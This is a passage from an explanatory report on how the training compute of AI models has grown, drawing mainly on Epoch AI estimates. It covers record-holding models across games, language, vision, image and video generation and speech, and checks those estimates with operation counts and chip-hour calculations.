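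The evidence for the slowdown is good, but the growth rate after it is uncertain. Epoch AI compared trend lines using a score that penalises extra complexity, where lower is better. A straight line scored 151.2 and a line with a bend scored 136.3. A line that also jumps at the bend scored 135.7, practically the same, and implies later growth of 6.7 times a year. Epoch AI accepts that growth of up to about seven times a year is possible. It found no clear bend for notable language models as a whole.

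The measured growth rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI began the series with the transformer because it had little earlier data, so the series omits GNMT, which came out nine months before. Between individual models, training compute grew about 13-fold a year from the first transformer to GPT-4, but only 3.5-fold a year from GNMT to GPT-4. Some of the catching up was therefore a return to a scale that language models had already reached in 2016.

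#### Leaving out two versions of AlphaGo

Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its trend in frontier training compute across all domains because most of their compute went into simulated games. Excluding them raised the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.8 to 4.1) to 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9).

Two programs from 2017 used so much compute that they raise the trend line at that date, which makes earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. They hardly affect the growth rate for the whole period from 2010, which is 5.3 times a year with or without them. The estimates are also closer together if the trend line is allowed to jump at the break, at 4.8 times a year without the two programs and 4.4 with them. The interval for language models after 2020 includes all of these rates, so the interpretation that language models were catching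 up doesn't depend on excluding the two programs.

Sevilla and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2022 with models that set a compute record. They found a doubling time of 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022 when they excluded the two programs. Including them lengthened it to 8.5 months according to their table, but to a year according to their text.

Epoch AI was unsure why the frontier slowed around 2018. It suggested that early experiments had been small for the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

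As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3's training compute. At fourfold annual growth, the largest model would have used 1e25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4e25 when Gemini Ultra did. At fivefold growth, the figures would be 3e25 and 8e25. The estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, fall in between. Extending the same trends to July 2025 gives 3.7e26 and 1.2e27 FLOP, and Grok 4, released that month, is closer to the fourfold trend.

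### Record holders under two counts

The next table shows which published model had the highest training compute from December 2014 on. The middle column uses Epoch AI's current figures. The right-hand column adds the compute for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which brings that model's total to about 3e23 FLOP if its games averaged 200 moves.

| From | Current figures | With AlphaGo Zero's self-play |
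|---|---|---|
| Dec 2014 | SNM-skip, language, 3.0e20 | Same |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan, games, 3.8e20 | Same |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo Lee, games, 1.9e21 | Same |
| Sep 2016 | GNMT, language, 6.6e21 | Same |
| Oct 2017 | GNMT | AlphaGo Zero, games, about 3e23 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101, vision, 8.7e21 | AlphaGo Zero |
| Sep 2019 | Megatron-BERT, language, 2.2e22 | AlphaGo Zero |
| 23 Oct 2019 | T5-11B, language, 3.3e22 | AlphaGo Zero |
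| 30 Oct 2019 | AlphaStar, games, 1.1e23 | AlphaGo Zero |
| Jan 2020 | AlphaStar and Meena (language), both 1.1e23 | AlphaGo Zero |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, language, 3.1e23 | GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, about level |
| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, language, 3.7e23 | Same |
| Sep 2021 | FLAN 137B, language, 2.0e24 | Same |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM, language, 2.5e24 | Same |
| Jun 2022 | Minerva, language, 2.7e24 | Same |
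| Mar 2023 | GPT-4, language and images, 2.1e25 | Same |
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, language and images, 2.2e25 | Same |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, language and images, 5.0e25 | Same |
| Feb 2025 | Grok 3, language and images, 3.5e26 | Same |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4, language, images and speech, 5.0e26 | Same |

The FLAN entry is doubtful because Google fine-tuned FLAN from the pretrained model behind LaMDA, which Epoch AI lists at only 3.6e23 FLOP. Without FLAN, the language models Megatron-Turing NLG (October 2021) and then ERNIE 3.0 Titan (December 2021) would have held the record until PaLM.

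On current figures, games held the record for the largest training run for about a year from October 2015 and again for a few months from October 2019. Google's chatbot Meena matched the game-playing system AlphaStar in January 2020, and GPT-3 passed both in May. In the same data, the record moved between vision, language and games eleven times from 2010 to 2020, so there was no single moment when language overtook games.

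With self-play included, games held the record for the largest training run for at least two and a half years, starting with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. GPT-3 ended that lead, unless AlphaGo Zero used slightly more compute than estimated, in which case Jurassic-1-Jumbo ended it in August 2021. If AlphaGo Zero's games were much shorter than 200 moves, AlphaStar may have taken the record in 2019, but games would still have held it until GPT-3.

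This long lead once made AI progress look slow. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov wrote in a 2021 LessWrong post on the compute trend that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implied that the record had taken more than two years to double. On Epoch AI's current figures, the record rose 47-fold between AlphaGo Zero's publication and GPT-3's.

Language models passed the largest game system for good in 2020 or 2021, whether or not self-play is counted. Games led the field until 2020 only if it is counted. Every later record holder is a language model or combines language with images or sound. The gap is now so large that including self-play would not put games back in the lead. Training Grok 4 took about 4,500 times as much compute as AlphaStar and 1,600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero with its self-play.

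A separate 2025 search by Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 1e25 FLOP. Thirty are language models, many of which also accept images, and three generate video. Epoch AI also looked for game-playing, biology and audio-generation models trained with that much compute and found none.

### Growth since 2020 and the largest runs now

Training compute for the five largest language models at each date has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to a September 2026 summary by Epoch AI. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was slower, at 4.2-fold a year, partly because GPT-3 used much more training compute than other language models when it appeared.

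Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips per run, longer runs and better chips. It estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, which is close to the measured rate.

That pace may be hard to keep up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs grow twice as fast, they must last longer or take up a growing share of new chips, which companies also need for other work. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes one much larger run that would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needs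 the chips to serve users and run experiments. He added that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more capacity each year.

As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run with a published Epoch AI estimate, at 5.0e26 FLOP. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by xAI about how far it had scaled up from Grok 3. Epoch AI also estimates that the training used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 peaks at 9.9e14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching 5.0e26 FLOP in that time would take 57% utilisation. That is higher than usual, which suggests either that xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic for some of the work or that one of the two estimates is off.

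Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, about 107 times the outside estimate for GPT-3. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so each dollar bought roughly 15 times as much training compute as in 2020, although the two cost estimates use different methods.

Other recent estimates are no more certain. In its search for models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI gives 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3, while its main list gives 3.5e26. For GPT-4.5, the two figures are 6.4e25 and 2.1e26. When Epoch AI took models whose training compute was known and tried to infer that compute from their benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

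Larger runs have almost certainly taken place since Grok 4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could, in December 2025, do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A single run using the whole site for that long would take about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. Informal calculations from chip numbers suggest that the largest models of early 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, used around 1e27 FLOP, but the companies have published no totals. Epoch AI had earlier projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

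Grok 5 may set the next record for training compute. SpaceX confirmed in a stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, that the model was in training at the Colossus II data centre. In April, Elon Musk had described seven models in training there, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't specify which would become Grok 5. Parameter counts alone aren't enough to estimate its training compute. The company still hadn't released the model in early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

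### Reinforcement learning in language-model training

Language models now also learn from data they generate themselves, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, with a reward based on human preferences, but it added very little to the compute used to train GPT-3. Reinforcement learning used more compute with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

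A typical method starts with a pretrained model and a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. The model generates a group of answers, perhaps 16, and the program scores them. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. The updated model generates the next group, so the data depend on the current model, as in self-play, though people usually supply the problems and the checking program.

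For a model with N active parameters, the usual operation counts give

reinforcement learning compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens learned from

Generating answers takes a quarter of the total compute if training uses every answer once. It takes half if the developer discards two out of three answers, which can easily happen because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no training signal. AlphaGo Zero's tree search used about 530 times as much compute as its learning did, so counting the compute used for generation matters much less for a language model than it did for a Go program.

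In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of their operations. A transformer processes all the tokens in a passage together during pretraining, but it generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. During generation, the chips spend much of their time moving parameters out of memory. An estimate from chip-hours that assumes normal pretraining utilisation will therefore overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning.

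The few available figures suggest that the amount of compute added to train reasoning models varies widely. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, at 3.4e24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, at 4.0e24, so the extra training made up about 15% of R1's total. It lists Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and the Qwen2.5-32B model it was built on at the same 3.5e24 FLOP, so any extra compute was too small to show after rounding. In contrast, a slide in xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had taken as much compute as pretraining. xAI may have been comparing chip time, in which case reinforcement learning's share of operations would be lower.

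Developers have a strong reason to use more reasoning training. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

Training compute is harder to estimate for reasoning models. They use extra compute when they answer, which raises their benchmark scores, so Epoch AI does not infer their training compute from those scores. It judges that o1 and its successor o3 were probably trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, but gives no figure for either.

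## Image recognition, vision encoders, and image and video generation

In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, beat every earlier method in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Training it took 4.7e17 FLOP. Google's ViT-22B took 1.9e23 FLOP in February 2023, and Epoch AI lists no larger model built only to analyse images. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the models in between, with the images each one was trained on.

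| Model | Date | Training images | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | 1.3 million labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 4.7e17 |
| VGG16 | Sep 2014 | ImageNet | 1.2e19 |
| ResNet-152 | Dec 2015 | ImageNet | 1.0e19 |
| JFT | Jul 2017 | 300 million labelled web images | 8.4e20 |
| ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | Instagram photographs with hashtags | 8.7e21 |
| Noisy Student | Nov 2019 | ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled web images | 2.6e22 |
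| ViT-Huge/14 | Oct 2020 | 303 million labelled web images | 4.3e21 |
| ViT-G/14 | Jun 2021 | Almost 3 billion labelled web images | 5.8e22 |
| ViT-22B | Feb 2023 | About 4 billion labelled web images | 1.9e23 |

Compute grew about 400,000-fold in 10.4 years, which gives a yearly growth factor of

(1.9e23 ÷ 4.7e17)^(1 ÷ 10.4) ≈ 3.5

This is below the 4.4-fold a year for all notable models, and most of the growth came early. Compute rose 5.8-fold a year from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 1.9-fold a year from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-22B. Over that second period, compute for the largest language models grew about tenfold a year until mid-2020 and fivefold a year after that.

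The figure for ViT-22B may be too low by half. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report 177,000 training steps with about 65,000 images each. The model cuts every image into 256 patches, which it treats as tokens, so the usual operation count is

6 × 2.17e10 parameters × 177,000 × 65,536 × 256 = 3.9e23 FLOP

The word "core" may explain the difference. Google gives a training speed of 1,150 tokens per second per core, which works out to 1.5e14 FLOP per second. That is 55% of the peak speed of a whole TPU v4 chip, which matches the utilisation Google reports, so "core" must mean chip here. Each chip has two cores, so an estimator who counted them separately would halve the training time and arrive at 1.9e23 FLOP. With the higher total, growth since AlexNet is 3.7-fold a year.

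Larger networks account for most of the increase in training compute from AlexNet to ViT-22B. AlexNet went through its training set about 90 times, processing roughly 120 million images. ViT-22B processed 11.6 billion, about 100 times as many, and used about 8,000 times as much compute on each.

### From labelled photographs to web images

People sorted ImageNet's 1.3 million contest photographs into 1,000 categories by hand. Nobody could do this for billions of images, so developers looked for labels that required less manual work. Facebook trained ResNeXt-101 to predict the hashtags that Instagram users had added to their photographs. Google built JFT, a private collection with semi-automatic labels that contain many errors (the 2017 model in the table shares its name). Noisy Student used a network trained on ImageNet to predict labels for 300 million web images, then trained a larger network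 on both sets.

The design of the networks changed too. The structure of a convolutional network already assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped most of these assumptions. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives

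number of patches = H × W ÷ P²

A 224 × 224 pixel image divides into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector with one matrix multiplication and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. It then feeds the sequence into a standard transformer as if the patches were words. An extra vector at the start of the sequence gathers information from all the patches, and a small classifier predicts the image's category from it.

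Vision transformers assume less about images than convolutional networks do, so they have to learn more from data. When trained only on ImageNet, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 9 million training images from the larger JFT dataset, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed, but with 90 million it did better. When trained on all 303 million JFT images, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same average accuracy on five test datasets.

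ViT-Huge, the largest of them, matched Noisy Student's accuracy on ImageNet (88.55% against about 88.5%). It needed 2,500 days of training on one TPU core, compared with 12,300 for Noisy Student. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that different training schedules and optimisers may explain part of this gap. A similar change had occurred in translation three years earlier, when the first transformer outperformed far larger recurrent networks. In both fields, the new design first reduced the compute needed to train leading models, and developers then scaled it up. ViT-G/14 appeared less than eight months after ViT-Huge and used 13 times as much compute.

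### Diminishing returns on ImageNet

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, measured how much accuracy extra compute buys. They trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. For the best model at each level of compute C, the error rate E followed

E = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

where a, b, c and d are constants fitted to the results. Over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, this is close to a plain power law, like the one for language models. The constant d matters only for very small models, because even a trivial classifier gets some answers right. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and the largest models had already begun to level off towards it.

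Some of that remaining error probably comes from ImageNet itself. ViT-G/14 raised accuracy from ViT-Huge's 88.55% to 90.45%, but only from 90.72% to 90.81% on a version of the test with cleaned-up labels. The gain was larger on a harder task. When the researchers froze the network and trained a simple classifier on ten examples per category, ViT-G/14 reached 84.86%, more than five points above ViT-Huge.

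ViT-22B continued this pattern. Google compared it with ViT-e, its previous largest vision transformer, which had 3.9 billion parameters. With a simple classifier on top of the frozen network, ViT-22B reached 89.51% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 89.26% for ViT-e. When Google fine-tuned both networks on ImageNet, ViT-22B reached 90.6% and ViT-e 90.7%.

The gains were clearer on other tests. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the fine-tuned ViT-22B scored 76.7%, compared with 72.5% for ViT-e. In street scenes, a simple readout from the frozen network estimated distances with about a quarter less squared error. ViT-22B also classified objects more as people do. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people classify it by shape 96% of the time, compared with 87% for ViT-22B and only 20–30%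 for most networks.

Google had to solve a stability problem to train a model of this size. At around 8 billion parameters, the scores that compare queries with keys grew above 50,000. The softmax then gave nearly all the weight to a single patch, and the training error began to rise. Normalising the queries and keys before comparing them fixed this. Part of the delay in scaling vision transformers was therefore technical, but the ImageNet results also gave developers less reason to scale quickly.

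Google also trained a model with 86 million parameters to reproduce ViT-22B's outputs, a method known as distillation. The smaller model kept most of ViT-22B's accuracy on ImageNet, reaching 88.6% with one 250th of the parameters.

### Vision encoders

Much of the work on image recognition now goes into vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers that other models can use. Three widely used encoders appeared within ten weeks of ViT-22B. Google DeepMind trained SigLIP to judge whether a caption belongs to an image, using 4.9e21 FLOP. Meta trained Segment Anything to outline whatever object the user points to, using 7.8e21 FLOP, and trained DINOv2 on images without captions or labels, using 7.4e21 FLOP. Even on the lower estimate, ViT-22B used 24 to 39 times as much compute as these encoders.

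A small encoder is often enough because a language model interprets its output. When the system answers a question about a photograph, the encoder supplies hundreds of vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. The encoder has to preserve what is visible, such as the letters on a street sign, but it doesn't have to work out what the sign means or implies, because the language model has already learned that from trillions of words.

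In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined a 2-billion-parameter encoder with an 8-billion-parameter language model. The pair scored 94.6 on DocVQA, a test with questions about scanned documents. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B joined SigLIP to a language model that had taken about 600 times as much compute to train as SigLIP. A small encoder also saves compute in use, because the encoder has to process every image and video frame. ViT-22B's results on ObjectNet and on estimating distances suggest that larger encoders still capture some information that smaller ones don't, although distillation can pass part of that advantage to smaller encoders.

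#### Whether any encoder has passed ViT-22B

Later encoders came closer to ViT-22B. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters that trained for a million steps on 3.7 million patches per step. The operation count is

6 × 6.7e9 × 3.7e6 × 1e6 = 1.5e23 FLOP

Meta also reported 61,440 hours on H100 chips, which would be 1.1e23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. Matching the operation count in that time would require 68% utilisation, so Meta may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for some of the work. Even at 100% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours would yield only 2.2e23 FLOP, well below the operation count for ViT-22B.

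Similar calculations put three other encoders below ViT-22B:

- The largest Perception Encoder trained on 86 billion samples. It took about 1.6e23 FLOP if Meta used the same mix of image sizes as in its smaller experiments.
- The largest version of Meta's MetaCLIP took 368,640 hours on A100 chips, or about 1.2e23 FLOP at 30% utilisation.
- Google's SigLIP 2 trained on about 40 billion image-text pairs. For its largest version, with about a billion parameters, that comes to roughly 6e22 FLOP at 256 patches per image.

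These figures are rough. DINOv3, Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP used about 30–40% as much training compute as ViT-22B, for which the same method gives 3.9e23 FLOP.

Researchers still treated DINOv3 as current in autumn 2026. *UltraBench 2* (September 2026), a comparison of models for ultrasound images, includes it as a strong general-purpose baseline. The comparison uses four distilled versions with 86 million to 307 million parameters, not the original. Siméoni and colleagues report that a somewhat larger distilled version, with about an eighth of the original's parameters, performs on a par with the original. A developer can therefore train one large encoder and distill it into smaller ones for others to use.

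#### Learning without labels

Training without labels helped language models grow quickly, and DINOv3 shows why it took longer to work for images. In 2020, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches scored four points lower on ImageNet than one trained on labels. The DINO models instead train a student network on both large and small crops of an image to match a teacher network's outputs for the large crops. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so training needs no human labels.

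This worked well for naming the main object in an image, and accuracy kept rising as training continued. But after about 200,000 steps the model became worse at segmentation, which means deciding which object each pixel belongs to. Vectors for unrelated patches had become too similar. The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a penalty for moving away from the patch similarities in an earlier version of the network:

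penalty = ‖X Xᵀ − Y Yᵀ‖²

X contains the current network's patch vectors for an image, and Y contains those of the earlier version. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The vectors can keep changing as long as these similarities stay about the same. Segmentation improved markedly within 10,000 steps of adding the penalty.

Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 projects used far more compute in total than their final training runs did. *DINOv2* (2023) estimates that the whole project used around 200,000 GPU-days, more than 200 times the final run. The DINOv3 project used about 9 million GPU-hours, almost 150 times the main training run. A research programme can therefore be substantial even when its final run is thousands of times smaller than those of the largest language models.

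### Image and video generation

The largest models that create images have used more compute than any that only recognise them. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the main models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | OpenAI | Jan 2021 | 4.7e22 |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Apr 2022 | 3.4e23 |
| Stable Diffusion | Runway and two German universities | Apr 2022 | 5.0e22 |
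| Imagen | Google | May 2022 | 1.5e22 |
| Parti | Google | Jun 2022 | 5.1e23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stability AI | Feb 2024 | 5.0e22 |
| Movie Gen Video | Meta | Oct 2024 | 1.6e24 |

Training compute for image generators rose 11-fold in the 17 months from DALL-E to Parti. It then stopped rising, at least among the models with an estimate. Stable Diffusion 3 has the same estimated training compute as the first Stable Diffusion, which came out almost two years earlier.

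Differences in design help explain the wide range. Parti works like a language model, representing an image as a sequence of tokens and predicting them one after another. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the network learns to predict the noise. To create an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image with one eighth of the width and height, which leaves 1/64 as many positions to process.

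Google published Imagen and Parti a month apart, and Parti's training compute figure is 34 times higher. Part of the gap comes from what the totals include. Imagen processes its prompts with part of T5, a language model whose largest version Epoch AI lists at 3.3e22 FLOP. That is more than Imagen's entire total, so the total must leave out T5's training compute. With all of it added, Parti's figure would still be about ten times higher.

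Video requires more compute than images because it adds time to width and height. A ten-second clip at 16 frames per second contains 160 images. Compression removes some of the repetition between frames, but the number of tokens still grows with the length of the clip. If every token attends to every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. Movie Gen Video took three times as much training compute as Parti and 32 times as much as Stable Diffusion 3.

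Movie Gen Video is also the last dedicated image or video generator in the list, which runs to September 2025. The list includes only models with a compute estimate, so growth may have continued after Movie Gen Video. Epoch AI searched for models above 1e25 FLOP and found three video generators, so each probably used more than six times as much compute as Movie Gen Video.

In 2025, Google announced Veo 3 and OpenAI announced Sora 2, two of the leading video generators, without giving their training compute. Google DeepMind also gave no figure for Genie 3, a world model it presented in August 2025. A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to actions, so a user can move through the video while the model generates it. The game-playing program DreamerV3 also learned a world model, but on a far smaller scale.

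### Standalone vision compared with language

Vision and language models still used similar amounts of training compute in late 2019, when the image-recognition model Noisy Student used 2.6e22 FLOP and Google's language model T5-11B used 3.3e22. Epoch AI concludes that standalone vision models then fell behind and never caught up, and that the largest models came to handle images as well as text. By June 2022, Google's language model Minerva had used 37 times as much compute as CoCa, then the largest image-recognition model. GPT-4, released a month after ViT-22B, used about 110 times the compute listed for ViT-22B.

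The size of the gap depends on what counts as a vision model. Epoch AI's vision series excludes DALL-E 2 and Parti, which are labeled as image generation, but includes Movie Gen Video. The largest entry in the series is LLaVA-OneVision-72B, at 3.0e24 FLOP. Qwen2-72B, the language model inside it, is also listed at 3.0e24 FLOP, so almost none of that compute went into visual training.

Including Parti would reduce the June 2022 gap in training compute from 37-fold to about fivefold. In October 2024, Movie Gen Video's training compute was about 31 times smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. If the three video generators did pass 1e25 FLOP, Grok 4 used at most 50 times as much compute as the largest of them, less than half the gap between ViT-22B and GPT-4.

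## Speech models

DistBelief Speech, a Google speech recognition network from December 2012, took 3.1e17 FLOP to train, somewhat less than AlexNet had needed for images three months earlier. Google's ContextNet + Noisy Student took 8.2e21 FLOP in 2020. These figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which lists no larger training run for a speech-only model up to OpenAI's Whisper.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
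|---|---|---|---|
| DistBelief Speech | Google | Dec 2012 | 3.1e17 |
| ReLU-Speech | Google and two universities | May 2013 | 1.3e17 |
| TC-DNN-BLSTM-DNN | Carnegie Mellon University | Apr 2015 | 1.9e17 |
| Big-Little Net (speech) | IBM | Jul 2018 | 4.3e17 |
| ContextNet + Noisy Student | Google | Jan 2020 | 8.2e21 |
| Conformer + wav2vec 2.0 + Noisy Student | Google | Oct 2020 | 7.6e21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Facebook | Oct 2020 | 3.9e21 |
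| HuBERT | Facebook | Jul 2021 | 5.5e21 |
| Whisper | OpenAI | Sep 2022 | 4.2e21 |

From the first entry to the largest, the yearly growth factor is

(8.2e21 ÷ 3.1e17)^(1 ÷ 7.1) ≈ 4.2

This rate is close to that for all notable models, but growth was uneven. Compute rose by only 40% in the five and a half years to Big-Little Net, then grew 19,000-fold in less than two years. Gaps in the list may exaggerate how slow growth was before Big-Little Net. For example, the list omits Deep Speech 2, a well-known Baidu system from 2015. The listed figures stop rising after 2020, and Whisper's is about half of ContextNet's.

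### Learning from transcripts and from raw audio

Early speech models learned from recordings that people had transcribed. The network predicted the words or letters in each clip, and training reduced the mismatch with the transcript. Transcripts were expensive, so a typical academic dataset had only about 1,000 hours of speech.

One way around this was to let a network write the transcripts. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the Noisy Student method from image recognition to 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks and about 60,000 hours without transcripts. They blanked out parts of the sound to make the task harder for each new network, which then transcribed the recordings for the next round. After four rounds, the word error rate on clean recordings fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, and on harder ones from 4.1% to 3.4%.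 (This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript.)

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, did without transcripts for most of the training. Their network turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a vector and hides about half of these vectors, in stretches of 0.3 seconds on average. A separate module assigns each moment one of up to 102,400 sound units, which the network learns along the way. For each hidden moment, a transformer has to pick the true unit from a line-up that includes 100 false ones from elsewhere in the same recording. Training reduces

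−log [exp(sim(c, q) ÷ κ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(c, q′) ÷ κ)]

plus a term that encourages the network to use all the units. Here c is the transformer's output at the hidden moment, q is the true unit, q′ runs over the whole line-up, sim measures similarity and κ is a constant. After training on 53,200 hours of audio, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach an error rate of 4.8% on clean recordings, with the help of a separate language model.

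*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler training task than choosing the right answer from several candidates. It sorted short slices of sound into 100 clusters and trained a network to predict the cluster of each hidden slice. It then clustered the network's internal vectors and trained again on these better labels. The clusters don't have to match real speech sounds, as long as they are consistent. Increasing the model's size from 317 million to 964 million parameters cut errors on the harder test recordings by up to 13%.

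Whisper was again trained on transcribed speech, but the transcripts came from the internet. For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had text attached. They call this weak supervision because nobody had checked the text. They filtered out many bad transcripts, including ones produced by other speech recognisers. Of the total, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English translations. The model has an encoder that processes 30 seconds of sound at a time and a decoder that writes the text one token after another, as a language model does.

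### What the speech totals include

ContextNet's place at the top of the list depends on how Epoch AI counted. Park and colleagues trained five networks in succession, each on 128 TPU chips for one to three days. If these were third-generation chips, which peak at 1.23e14 FLOP per second, and each run took three days at 40% utilisation, the total is

5 × 3 × 86,400 seconds × 128 chips × 1.23e14 × 0.4 = 8.2e21 FLOP

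This equals Epoch AI's figure, so that figure probably covers all five networks at the longest reported training time. On the same assumptions, the last network alone would have taken at most 1.6e21 FLOP. The other four only supplied transcripts for the next round of training, much as self-play supplied positions for AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI now appears to leave self-play out of its compute estimates.

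The figures for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT look high for a different reason. Hsu and colleagues report 400,000 training steps with up to 5,760 seconds of audio each, at 50 positions per second. The usual operation count gives

6 × 9.64e8 parameters × 288,000 positions × 400,000 steps = 6.7e20 FLOP

or about an eighth of Epoch AI's figure. The same count for wav2vec 2.0 is 5.5e20 FLOP, a seventh of the listed value. But Baevski and colleagues used 128 V100 chips for 5.2 days, which would yield 2.2e21 FLOP at 30% utilisation. Either the chips ran at only about 8% of their peak speed, or the operation count misses a lot of work. Poor utilisation seems more likely, since the parts that the count leaves out are fairly small.

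The two methods roughly agree for Whisper. Its largest version has 1.55 billion parameters and trained for about a million steps of 256 clips each, with 1,500 positions per clip. That comes to 3.7e21 FLOP, a slight overestimate because the decoder handles fewer positions than the encoder. OpenAI later trained a second version for 2.5 times as long, which would take about 9e21 FLOP by this count, so the ranking within 2020–2022 is unreliable. Still, all the estimates fall between about 5e20 and 1e22 FLOP, at a time when the largest language models had passed 1e23.

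### What Whisper gained from scale

Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on different shares of the data. The table gives some of the results, with English error rates averaged over 12 test sets. BLEU is a score for translation into English, where higher is better.

| Hours of audio | English word error rate | Multilingual word error rate | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
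| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

The last 12.5-fold increase in data lowered the English error rate by one percentage point and the multilingual rate by seven. As models grew from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, they kept improving at multilingual recognition, translation and language identification, while gains in English recognition tailed off. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data.

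Radford and colleagues suggested that returns may have diminished because the models were too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from so much data. Alternatively, speech recognition may have been nearing the limit of what more data could improve. They wrote that deciding between these explanations would require scaling laws for speech. Speech developers considering a much larger training run had less evidence to guide them than language model developers, who had scaling laws from January 2020. *OWLS* (2025), a later study of scaling in multilingual speech models, notes that most earlier work covered a single task or only a few languages.

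OpenAI's Whisper model transcribes English almost as accurately as professionals do. OpenAI sent 25 recordings to five professional transcription services for comparison. The four that relied entirely on people beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point, and the one that gave its transcribers computer assistance beat it by 1.15 points.

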